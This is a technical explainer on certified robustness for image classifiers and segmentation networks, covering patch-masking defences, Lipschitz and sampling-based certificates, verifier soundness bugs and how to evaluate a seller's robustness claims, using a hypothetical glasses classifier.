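Someone who wants to fool the glasses classifier in person can wear a printed sticker, but they can't adjust every pixel by a fraction of a grey level. In a patch attack, the attacker replaces all the pixels in one small region with any values they choose. A square of 36 by 36 pixels covers 2% of a 256-by-256 photograph, and turning it from black to white changes the photograph by about 62 in ℓ2 distance, 55 times the owner's target radius of 1.13. Even so, patch certificates for ImageNet photographs take only seconds to compute, and the best methods certify more than half of the photographs.

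### Hiding the patch

The defence covers part of the photograph with a blank square, called a mask, and runs the network on the rest. It uses a fixed set of masks, placed so that at least one completely covers the patch wherever the attacker puts it.

Suppose the network classifies the clean photograph as "glasses", both unmasked and under every mask in the set. An attacker then adds a patch. Under the mask that covers the patch, the attacked photograph is identical to the clean one, so the network still classifies it as "glasses". If the patch changes the label of the unmasked photograph, the two labels differ and the system raises an alarm. The guarantee that no patch can change the label without raising an alarm is called certified detection.

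Certified recovery requires the system to return the right answer despite the patch. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, achieves this with pairs of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, set out the condition: the clean photograph must get the same answer under every pair of masks, including pairs that use one mask twice. The system then treats each incoming photograph as follows:

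1. Run the network on the unmasked photograph and under each single mask.
2. If a mask gives a different answer from the unmasked photograph, keep it in place and add every other mask in turn.
3. If the answer stays the same under all these additions, return it. If no mask passes this test, return the unmasked answer.

Suppose a patch changes the unmasked answer to "no glasses". The mask that hides the patch gives "glasses", and adding a second mask doesn't change the answer, because the network's input is then the clean photograph under two masks. The system therefore returns "glasses". If the patch leaves the unmasked answer at "glasses" but causes "no glasses" under some other mask, that mask fails the test, because adding the mask that hides the patch changes the answer back to "glasses".

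The proof uses only the network's answers, so it needs no bounds on neurons and works with any architecture.

### Counting the masks

A patch 36 pixels wide can start at 221 positions along each side of a 256-pixel photograph. A mask 72 pixels wide covers 37 of these positions, so six masks per side are enough, or 36 in total. Recovery runs the network once for each of the 36 single masks and once for each of the 630 pairs of different masks, which makes 666 runs.

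| Masks per side | Mask width | Share of photograph hidden by one mask | Runs with single masks | Runs with singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 146 | 33% | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 109 | 18% | 9 | 45 |
| 6 | 72 | 8% | 36 | 666 |
| 12 | 54 | 4% | 144 | 10,440 |
| 221 | 36 | 2% | 48,841 | 1.2 billion |

These numbers depend on the size of the patch relative to the photograph, not on the resolution, so a 1024-by-1024 photograph with a patch 144 pixels wide also needs 36 masks. The patch can be any shape that fits inside the square the masks were designed to cover.

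*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more conservative formula, which requires eight masks per side in this example because it also allows for patches centred on the photograph's edge.

Pairs of masks are a particular problem for the glasses classifier. Suppose the frame is 120 pixels wide. One 72-pixel mask leaves at least 48 pixels of it visible, but two masks side by side can hide almost all of it. The network would then reasonably output "no glasses", and the photograph would get no recovery certificate, even though a 36-pixel patch could never hide the whole frame. Smaller masks help but require more runs of the network. The owner could also settle for detection, which uses one mask at a time.

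The network must also be trained on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of images with an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but 60.0% after training on masked images. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. Each network was trained once and tested on 2,000 images, but a gain of 55 points is far too large to be due to chance.

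### Results on ImageNet

In 2021, certified accuracy against a patch covering 1% of an ImageNet photograph was at most 36.3%. *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 60.4% for detection by keeping only the most active neurons in an early layer, which reduced the number of regions to mask and false disagreements. A year later, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% for recovery against a patch twice as large, and 83.9% clean accuracy, according to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025).

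| Defence | Patch | Guarantee | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCert, 2021 | 1% | Detection | – | 60.4% |
| PatchCleanser, 2022 | 2% | Recovery | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with MSGreedyCutout training, 2023 | 2% | Recovery | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE, 2024 | 2% | Recovery | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| CertMask, 2025 | 2% | Detection; recovery doubtful | 84.5% | 75.5% |
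| MRCert, 2026 | 2% | Recovery | 81.3% | 39.5% |

CertMask has the highest figure, 75.5%, but its proofs show only that at least six masks cover each possible patch, not that the system returns the right label. When the masks disagree, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly six times or, if there is none, the majority class. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, the 2% test uses 1,176 masks. Suppose a patch fools the network under all but one of the masks that don't cover it. The correct label, "glasses", then appears seven times and "no glasses" 1,169 times, so the system returns "no glasses". Agreement under single masks on the clean photograph doesn't rule this out. The 75.5% is therefore best read as a detection result, which leaves 64.9% as the highest recovery figure in the table.

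The number of model runs grows linearly with the number of masks in CertMask and quadratically in PatchCleanser. But CertMask uses so many more masks that at these settings it needs more runs than PatchCleanser, which needs 666 with 36 masks.

MRCert's certified accuracy is lower, but unlike the other recovery methods, it can certify the right label after a patch has changed the model's answer. Certified accuracy is measured on clean test photographs, whereas a photograph that arrives in use may already carry a patch. If that patch has changed the model's answer, PatchCleanser may recover the right label but can't certify it, because the model gives different answers with the patch masked and with no mask. MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks. The clean photograph differs from the patched one only inside the patch, so it belongs to the patched photograph's perturbation set, and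 a certificate for the patched photograph guarantees that both get the same answer. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. Of the photographs for which the patch changed the model's answer, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1%, and PatchCURE none. MRCert took 34 hours on one GPU to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, or about 2.4 seconds each.

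Certification can cover larger patches if the user can accept several candidate labels. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the network's k highest-scoring classes. With patches 96 pixels wide, it still certified 29.9% to 57.3% of images across three datasets, including ImageNet.

### A label for every pixel

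To outline the glasses, a network has to label each pixel as frame or background, a task called semantic segmentation. For a 256-by-256 photograph, it produces 65,536 labels instead of one. Certifying that none of them can change is usually impossible, because pixels on the boundary between two objects have tiny margins. A more useful certificate bounds the number of pixels whose labels can change at once.

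Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, compute this bound from a network's Lipschitz constant. The constant limits how far the scores of all the pixels can move together. Changing one pixel's label uses up part of that movement, and because each pixel has its own scores, the squared amounts add up. If rᵢ is the certified radius of pixel i on its own, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can change a group of pixels only if

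sum of rᵢ² over the group ≤ ε².

The certificate assumes that the attacker changes the least robust pixels first. To find the largest group the attacker could change, the program sorts the pixels from smallest radius to largest and adds up the squared radii until the sum reaches ε².

Suppose every pixel in a 1024-by-1024 photograph has a certified radius of 0.001. At ε = 0.1, no pixel's label is certified individually, but at most (0.1/0.001)² = 10,000 labels can change at once, so at least 99% of the roughly one million labels stay the same.

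Massena and colleagues tested the method on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, at 1024 by 1024 pixels. The table compares it with SegCertify, a version of randomised smoothing for segmentation, and counts pixels on which SegCertify abstains as errors.

| ℓ2 radius | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 1 | 0.1 s |
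| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 80 | 62 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz network | 77.3% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 120 | 63 s |

A radius of 0.1 is very small for images of this size, because it lets an attacker change only about 650 of the 3.1 million values by one grey level each. To match the per-pixel strength of a 36/255 radius on CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be 4.52, about 45 times as large.

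Pixel accuracy also hides errors on small objects. For the "person" class, Massena and colleagues bounded the intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. This measure was 47.4% on clean images, but its guaranteed value fell to 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and to 3.8% at 0.1. People occupy few pixels, so an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on them. A wire frame of 400 pixels covers 0.6% of a 256-by-256 photograph, so a network that missed every frame pixel could still have a pixel accuracy of 99.4%. The owner should therefore ask for a certificate on the frame pixels alone.

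On 256-by-256 endoscope images of polyps, the same method gave an upper bound on the share of polyp pixels that an attack could make the network miss. The bound was 61% at a radius of 0.1 and 87% at 0.3. Real attacks may do less damage, because the bound allows some combinations of score changes that no perturbation can produce. Still, a surgeon could hardly rely on the guarantee even at 0.1, since it covers only about 39% of the polyp pixels.

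### Reachability from random samples

Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, certify existing segmentation networks without retraining them or adding noise at run time. Their method draws random images from the perturbation set, runs the network on each, and estimates a region that contains nearly all the outputs. It uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that finds a range that will contain a new random draw with a stated probability.

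In the simplest version, the program uses one batch of random images to find the average and typical spread of every score. It then draws a second batch of, say, 8,000 images. For each of these, it records the largest deviation of any score from its average, measured in units of that score's spread. It takes the second largest of the 8,000 recorded deviations as the limit, which gives every score a range around its average. The program marks a pixel as robust if the range for its original label lies entirely above the ranges for all other labels.

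Because one number summarises each image, the program doesn't need a separate statistical test for every pixel. It guarantees, with at least 99.7% confidence in the sample, that for at least 99.9% of perturbations drawn from the same distribution, all the pixels marked robust keep their original labels.

Separate ranges for millions of scores can be too wide because they don't capture how the scores vary together. The full method therefore compresses 4,000 sampled outputs to fewer dimensions and encloses them in a convex set. It uses conformal inference only to bound how far new outputs fall outside that set.

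| Images | Input | Values perturbed, at most | Share of draws covered | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 512 × 512 × 1 | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 304 × 304 × 1 | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| CamVid street scenes | 720 × 960 × 3 | 2,073,600 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes street scenes | 1024 × 2048 × 3 | 6,291,456 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The Cityscapes test used the simpler version with only 921 calibration samples. On the other three networks, α,β-CROWN and the star-set tool NNV both ran out of memory.

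In a further check, Hashemi and colleagues darkened 41,472 pixels of one CamVid image by random amounts, a million times. Only about three draws in a million fell outside the computed ranges, which were about twice as wide as the observed ranges. The statistical guarantee held comfortably, but it covers only random draws.

### Most perturbations or all of them

Suppose a linear classifier that detects glasses has a score difference of 2 on a photograph. Each of the photograph's 196,608 values has a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 per grey level, and the perturbation set allows every value to change by up to one level.

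If the changes are random and spread evenly between −1 and 1, they mostly cancel out. The change in the score difference has a standard deviation of 0.001 × √(196,608/3) = 0.256, so reversing the answer would take a draw nearly eight standard deviations from the mean. Among 8,000 random draws, the largest change in the score difference is likely to be about 1. The sampling method would label the classifier robust, and its guarantee would be correct.

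An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move the difference by 0.001 × 196,608 = 197. They can reverse the answer by shifting every value by just over a hundredth of a grey level. More samples wouldn't reveal this, because almost none of the perturbation set's volume lies near the harmful direction.

On Cityscapes, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.82, the sampling method left 0.08% of pixels uncertified, while SegCertify left 39%. But the guarantees differ, as Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge. SegCertify's guarantee, like that of other smoothing methods, covers every perturbation within the radius. A random perturbation of length 0.82 changes each of the 6.3 million values by about 0.08 grey levels, less than the rounding in an ordinary image file, and is unlikely to alter many labels.

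The weaker guarantee is enough when no attacker chooses the perturbation and the samples come from the process that produces it. A hospital could use it to check whether a lung-segmentation network tolerates the noise of a particular X-ray machine, drawing samples from recorded noise instead of uniformly from a ball. The hospital would have to repeat the analysis if the machine or its settings changed. The permitted failure rate also has to be low enough for the number of images the network processes. At 30 frames a second, a 0.1% failure rate allows about one failure every 33 seconds on a fixed scene.

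Sampling can therefore address camera noise for the glasses classifier. But if the classifier controls entry to a building, someone may choose the perturbation deliberately. The owner then needs a certificate that covers every perturbation in the set, and a separate certificate for stickers.

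## Judging a published claim of certified robustness

Suppose a seller offers the owner a finished glasses classifier with the claim "94% certified robust on high-resolution photographs". The claim could be accurate and the classifier still useless for controlling entry to a building. To judge the claim, the owner needs to know what image the network received, which photographs the seller tested, how large the radius is, how much clean accuracy was lost to obtain the certificate and what kind of guarantee the certificate gives. The owner should also check the verifier, because programs that prove robustness sometimes have bugs.

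### Which image reached the network?

The photographs in a dataset can be much larger than the network's input. ArcFace, for example, takes 112-by-112 crops, or 37,632 values. A seller who certified ArcFace on full-size CelebA-HQ photographs could truthfully say that they measured 1024 by 1024, although the network received about 1% as many values as each photograph contains.

Face recognition systems usually run a separate program that finds the eyes and mouth, then rotate and crop the photograph to put them in standard positions. A certificate for the recogniser covers changes to the finished crop, but an attacker who alters the original photograph may also make the first program misplace the eyes and so shift the crop. If neighbouring pixels differ by 0.05, a one-pixel shift changes the network's 37,632 input values by about 0.05 × √37,632 = 9.7 in ℓ2 distance. A certificate as strong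 per pixel as a radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10 would have a radius of 0.49 at this size, about one-twentieth of what it would need to cover that shift.

The owner should therefore ask for the height, width and number of channels of the certified function's input array, and for a list of every step between the camera and that array. A proof can include block averaging, because its effect on distances is known. A face detector is usually a neural network itself, so including it means verifying a second network.

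### How many photographs, and which ones?

Li and colleagues compared deterministic verifiers on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 60 seconds per image, and counted a time-out as a failure. With 100 images, a certified accuracy of 28% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

A benchmark can have many more problems than photographs. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark has 45 problems, but Ladner and colleagues explain that its proposers sampled only three photographs for each of three networks and tested each photograph at five radii. A counterexample at the smallest radius is also a counterexample at the four larger ones, so a single photograph can account for five refuted problems.

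Filtering has a larger effect. For the competition's vision transformers, the proposers removed every CIFAR-10 image for which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample, and every image that a basic method similar to CROWN could easily prove robust. They then drew 100 images per network from the rest. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 problems, or 61.5%. The next table shows two hypothetical networks for which that share would mean very different certified accuracies.

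| Out of 10,000 test images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Removed because the attack succeeds | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Removed because the basic method proves them | 3,000 | 500 |
| Left for the benchmark | 1,500 | 500 |
| Proved by the verifier (61.5% of those left) | 922 | 308 |
| Certified accuracy (both kinds of proof) | 39% | 8% |

Filtering makes sense in a competition because images that every tool can prove don't help rank the tools. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images that basic CROWN can prove, but it keeps some with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch false proofs. A seller who quotes the solved share of such a benchmark as certified accuracy is mistaken, since that share can be higher or lower than the certified accuracy.

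The competition also tests fewer problems on larger images. The time limits in a benchmark should total at most six hours, which allows 200 CIFAR-100 problems at 100 seconds each but only 18 VGG-16 problems at 20 minutes each. Even if those 18 were a random sample, a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of 85%.

Researchers also choose which datasets to report. Li and colleagues left Tiny-ImageNet out of their comparison of deterministic verifiers, and few of the tools would have certified much on it. On the largest of their CIFAR-10 networks, with about 200,000 neurons, only three of 17 verifiers certified any of the 100 images, even after training designed to make certification easier. When a paper reports no results beyond CIFAR-10, the owner should ask whether the method failed on anything larger.

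The teams that enter the competition also propose many of its benchmarks and vote on which ones belong in the main track. The α,β-CROWN team, which won in 2025 and 2026, proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, transformer and YOLO benchmarks. The organisers run every tool and other teams can propose benchmarks too, so this doesn't show that the results are unfair. However, teams choose their tools' settings for each benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues list reduced tuning as one idea for future competitions. A buyer who runs the same tool on a new network with default settings may get worse results.

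Comparisons of training methods have similar problems. According to *CTBench* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, past comparisons were often inconsistent and tested newer methods under more favourable conditions than older ones. If a seller's table copies a rival's figures from an old paper, the owner should ask for both methods to be retested with the same settings and verifier.

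### How large is the radius, and what did it cost?

At 256 by 256, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows a root-mean-square change of only 0.29 grey levels. The owner should convert every quoted radius this way before comparing it with others.

A claim of certified robustness to a named kind of change also needs to state how large a change the certificate covers. For the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues give a shift of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and a turn of 0.00025 degrees as examples of the camera movements covered. "Certified against camera movement" would accurately describe a proof on this benchmark, but it omits how small the movements are.

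The owner should also compare the certified network with one trained for the same task without certification. Li and colleagues trained their largest CIFAR-10 network in two ways and tested both versions at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Best certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 66% | 41% | 0% |
| Training for certification | 46% | 31% | 28% |

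Training for certification lowered clean accuracy by 20 points and accuracy under attack by 10. The second network's true robust accuracy on these images is between 28% and 31%, while the first's could be anywhere from 0% to 41%. The first network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it. An owner who needs a guarantee would still choose the second if 46% clean accuracy is good enough for the task.

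For the glasses classifier, overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 5% of the test faces wear glasses. A program that labels every photograph "no glasses" has a clean accuracy of 95%. Because its output never changes, it also has a certified accuracy of 95% at every radius, with a valid proof. The owner should ask for clean and certified accuracy separately for faces with and without glasses.

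### Does the guarantee cover every perturbation?

Some tools report a property as proved after testing only a sample of perturbations. SobolBox, a competition entrant, runs the network on points spread evenly through the perturbation set and searches more closely around the most extreme outputs. If no output violates the property, it reports a proof. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". In the competition's 2025 statistics, SobolBox still has 1,122 proofs in the main track, the third-highest total. For some larger networks, another entrant, NNV, uses conformal inference, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

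If a seller quotes "99.9%", the owner should ask what the figure measures. It could be the confidence that a smoothing certificate holds, and such a certificate covers every perturbation within the radius. Or it could be only the share of random perturbations that leave the model's answer unchanged.

Li and colleagues compare deterministic and probabilistic methods in separate experiments because the two kinds of certificate mean different things. Their leaderboard combines both but marks each probabilistic result with an asterisk. Sellers who quote one of those marked results should also say that it is probabilistic.

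### Could the proof be wrong?

If one verifier reports a proof that no other tool can reproduce, and no attack finds a counterexample, outsiders can't tell whether the tool is better than its rivals or has a bug. This happened in the 2023 competition, when a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every problem in the transformer benchmark. The benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound. ACT's perfect score on the same benchmark in 2026 is equally hard to check.

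Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with known counterexamples that attacks can't easily find. They started with small random inputs and random labels. For half of the inputs, they chose a point near the edge of the perturbation set as the counterexample. They trained each network to misclassify the chosen points by a small margin while correctly classifying every perturbation that PGD found. These aims conflict, and training on each new perturbation tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the researchers trained on all the perturbations from the last 300 passes through the data.

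Next they attacked each input with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. They kept the 206 counterexamples, across 26 networks, that neither attack could find. In the two networks they examined more closely, these points were very near the decision boundary. Changing the input values by less than 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1, was typically enough to restore the correct answer.

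Any proof of robustness for an input with a hidden counterexample must be false. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all reported such proofs. On one network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for all nine of these inputs when it split neurons into cases, and for six when it split input ranges. NeuralSAT reported proofs for nine and three, respectively. On two small transformers, Marabou reported proofs for 19 of 20 such inputs. PyRAT reported no false proofs on the networks it supported.

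α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had the same bug because both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute their bounds. Average pooling replaces each window of values with its average, then moves the window along. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width and gave wrong bounds without any warning when it didn't. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues shared their test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its connection to an outside solver, but nobody established the cause.

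The 8-by-8 block averaging suggested earlier for the glasses classifier would have avoided this bug, because its window moves by its own width. A version with overlapping windows could have received false certificates. Because α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share a library, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two programs with separate code.

Passing SoundnessBench doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, especially on large networks. Its inputs have at most 75 values. Zhou and colleagues chose this size on purpose and compare their method to fuzzing, in which programmers feed simple, artificial inputs to software to find bugs. On a large network, a faulty verifier might time out before reaching the faulty step.

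The owner can use the same method to train a small network with the same types of layer as the glasses classifier, plant counterexamples in it and check whether the seller's verifier reports any false proofs. A better long-term solution is a verifier that produces a proof another program can check. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require such proofs in the competition, but so far only some verifiers can produce them.

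### When two machines disagree

In 2025, the competition organisers found counterexamples that changed a network's answer on one machine but not on another. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. If the subtraction comes first, the result is 1. Different chips add up a layer's inputs in different orders, so the network's scores differ slightly between them. When two classes have nearly equal scores, this difference can change which class the network picks.

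Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the tools twice. The first count accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the organisers' machine. The second also accepted near misses of up to one millionth. Under the second count, five tools lost a total of 433 proofs, and 433 more results were listed as incorrect. SobolBox lost 382 of the proofs, while α,β-CROWN lost none. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

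Some of the 433 proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold under the exact limits and still fail once a tolerance loosens them. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct.

In 2026, the organisers required the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set and ran the network on a fixed version of the software. A counterexample counts against any tool that claimed a proof if it exactly breaks the property, while one that misses by up to 0.0001 still earns full points but doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise because the reference program also rounds its results.

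The owner can reduce this risk by asking for the smallest score difference that the verifier guaranteed for each certified photograph. If the scores on the seller's and owner's machines differ by about 0.00001 and the guaranteed difference is 0.01, rounding is unlikely to matter. If the guaranteed difference is 0.000001, the certificate may not hold on the owner's machine. The verifier's own bounds also involve rounding. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for this rounding on an ordinary processor, but they don't make the same claim for graphics processors, which most competition tools use.

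### Do rankings on small images carry over?

A seller's figures from small images might still show which method is best on large ones. The table compares LipNeXt and BRONet, two Lipschitz methods described earlier, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, both trained without generated images.

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image side | 32 | 64 | 224 |
| Classes | 10 | 200 | 1,000 |
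| Training images | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1.3 million |
| Higher certified accuracy | LipNeXt | LipNeXt | LipNeXt |
| Lead over BRONet | 2.6 points | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |

The order is the same on all three datasets, but this is weak evidence that rankings carry over. If a coin toss decided the order on each dataset, all three would still agree one time in four. Training data can also reverse the order. On ImageNet, BRONet trained with generated images had a slightly higher certified accuracy than the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which used none. The three radii are not matched per pixel, and the LipNeXt paper reports no result for BRONet at the ImageNet radius that would match CIFAR-10's.

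Verifiers can rank differently on different networks even when the image size is the same. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, an exact solver certified 19 of 100 images on a network with 50 neurons, while interval bounds certified none. On a network with 200,000 neurons that was trained for certification, interval bounds certified 28 and the exact solver none. Both networks took 32-by-32 images, but they differed in training as well as size. Networks for large photographs usually have many more neurons, so the verifier that is most precise on a small benchmark may be the first to fail on them.

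In theory, the ranking of randomised smoothing under ℓ∞ should change at higher resolution. In August 2022, smoothing led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of Li and colleagues at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with 68.2% certified accuracy against 60.5% for the best deterministic method. To certify that radius, smoothing needs an ℓ2 radius of 0.43 for 32 by 32 images and 3.5 for 256 by 256 images. A radius of 3.5 is more than smoothing can certify with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, so its certified accuracy at 256 by 256 would be zero with those settings.

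### An experiment that would isolate resolution

CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet differ in resolution, subjects, number of classes and amount of training data. When certified accuracy falls from one to the next, readers can't tell from the figures alone which difference is responsible. The LiResNet results suggest that the number of classes matters more than image size, but they come from different pictures and networks of different widths.

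A better experiment would use the same faces and labels at every size. Researchers could start with the 30,000 full-size CelebA-HQ photographs and average blocks of pixels to produce copies at 256, 128, 64 and 32 pixels per side. The training set should contain the same people at every size, and the test set should contain a different group. One label should depend on large areas of the image, such as wearing a hat, and another on fine detail, such as wearing glasses.

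To keep the strength per pixel constant, the ℓ2 radius should be 1.13 at 256 pixels, 0.56 at 128, 0.28 at 64 and 0.14 at 32. Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts at each size, because settings that work well at 32 pixels may not suit 256. With 3,000 test faces, a certified accuracy of 80% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points.

Larger photographs contain more pixel values and more detail. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers create a fourth set of images by enlarging the 32-by-32 faces to 256 by 256. They repeat each pixel, which adds values but no detail.

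| Images | Values read by the network | Detail | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size 32 by 32 | 3,072 | Coarse | 0.14 |
| 32 by 32, enlarged to 256 by 256 | 196,608 | Coarse | 1.13 |
| Original size 256 by 256 | 196,608 | Fine | 1.13 |

By the resampling rule, the best possible certified accuracy is the same in the first two rows. If a method does worse in the second row, the extra values alone are the cause. The difference between the second and third rows shows whether fine detail helps or hurts. Kumar and colleagues did part of this experiment with shrunken CIFAR-10 images, but they used only smoothing and all their images were small.

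### Two views of small benchmarks

Researchers who develop verifiers have good reasons to use small images. To test whether a new bound is tighter than an old one, they need to run both on the same networks and images, which is more practical when the networks are small. Even with 100 images and a limit of 60 seconds each, the comparisons by Li and colleagues took about two and a half months of computing. On photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, most of the same tools would have run out of time or memory, and the results would have shown only that they failed. Small networks also make it practical to plant counterexamples and check for false proofs.

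The same benchmarks leave out the main difficulties that someone deploying a classifier would face. Developers who test a method only on CIFAR-10 may never notice how fast its memory use grows with resolution. Scores on small benchmarks can also rise because of improvements that may not matter at larger sizes, such as faster case splitting on networks with few unstable neurons.

Benchmarks can also become too easy to help measure progress. In 2026, one of the competition's organisers entered SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN. Part of its purpose is to identify benchmarks that such a simple program can almost completely solve.

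A result on small images is therefore good evidence that one algorithm gives tighter bounds than another on similar networks, but poor evidence of certified accuracy on large photographs. The owner can use small benchmarks to choose two or three methods to try, but has to measure certified accuracy on faces at the size the system will use.

### Compression, blur and lighting

Ordinary changes to a photograph are usually much larger than a certificate's radius. A JPEG copy that looks like the original commonly has a root-mean-square error of two to five grey levels. At 256 by 256, this is an ℓ2 distance of 3.5 to 8.7, while the owner's target radius is 1.13. Blurring only the wire frame, by averaging each pixel with its two neighbours across the wire, changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of about 8.

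The certificate doesn't cover any of these changes, but training for certification might still make a network more resistant to them. *CTBench* tested this on MNIST-C, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with 15 kinds of corruption. Networks trained for certification generally did better than ordinary ones, but both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness. Certified training helped with a corruption that reduces the digits to their edges, while adversarial training did better on digits with a stripe added.

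One possible explanation for the failure on brightness is that these networks learn to treat every pixel as either ink or background, with a cut-off in between. This protects them against small changes to each pixel, but brightening the whole image can push the background past the cut-off. Whatever the cause, the result should concern the owner, because lighting is one of the most common differences between face photographs. However, the test used 28-by-28 greyscale digits, so it can't show how a classifier of colour faces would behave.

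A certificate also applies to a single photograph, and a photograph taken in use may already be blurred or compressed. The classifier may give it a smaller certified radius than a clean version, or none. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) studies certified defences on corrupted images and ways of altering the training images to strengthen the guarantees there. Its background section covers standard corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 15 corruptions at five levels of severity.

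The owner can run a similar test on the glasses classifier by making compressed, blurred, darkened and brightened copies of the 3,000 held-out faces. For each kind of change, the owner should record clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 1.13, separately for faces with and without glasses. If certified accuracy falls sharply on compressed photographs and the cameras at the door send compressed images, the seller's figure for clean photographs overstates the certified accuracy to expect at the door.

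### Two statements about the glasses classifier

Suppose the owner trains a Lipschitz network and tests it on 3,000 held-out faces, of which 150 wear glasses. The following statement would be justified by these invented but plausible results:

> We tested the classifier on 3,000 CelebA-HQ faces that we had not used in training, and excluded none. It correctly labelled 96% of the 150 faces with glasses and 99% of the 2,850 without. For 70% of the faces with glasses and 95% of those without, the label was correct and we have a deterministic proof that no change to the 256-by-256 input with an ℓ2 norm below 1.13 (0.65 grey levels, root mean square) can change that label. The proof assumes exact arithmetic. It does not cover stickers, changes of pose or lighting, compression, or mistakes in cropping the face.

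The same results could also lead to this one:

> Our glasses detector is 94% certified robust against adversarial attacks on high-resolution photographs.

The 94% is the certified accuracy on all 3,000 faces together, so it doesn't show that the figure for faces with glasses is 70%. It is also lower than the 95% that a program would get by always answering "no glasses". The second statement gives no radius or distance, and "adversarial attacks" would include a printed sticker, which the proof doesn't cover.
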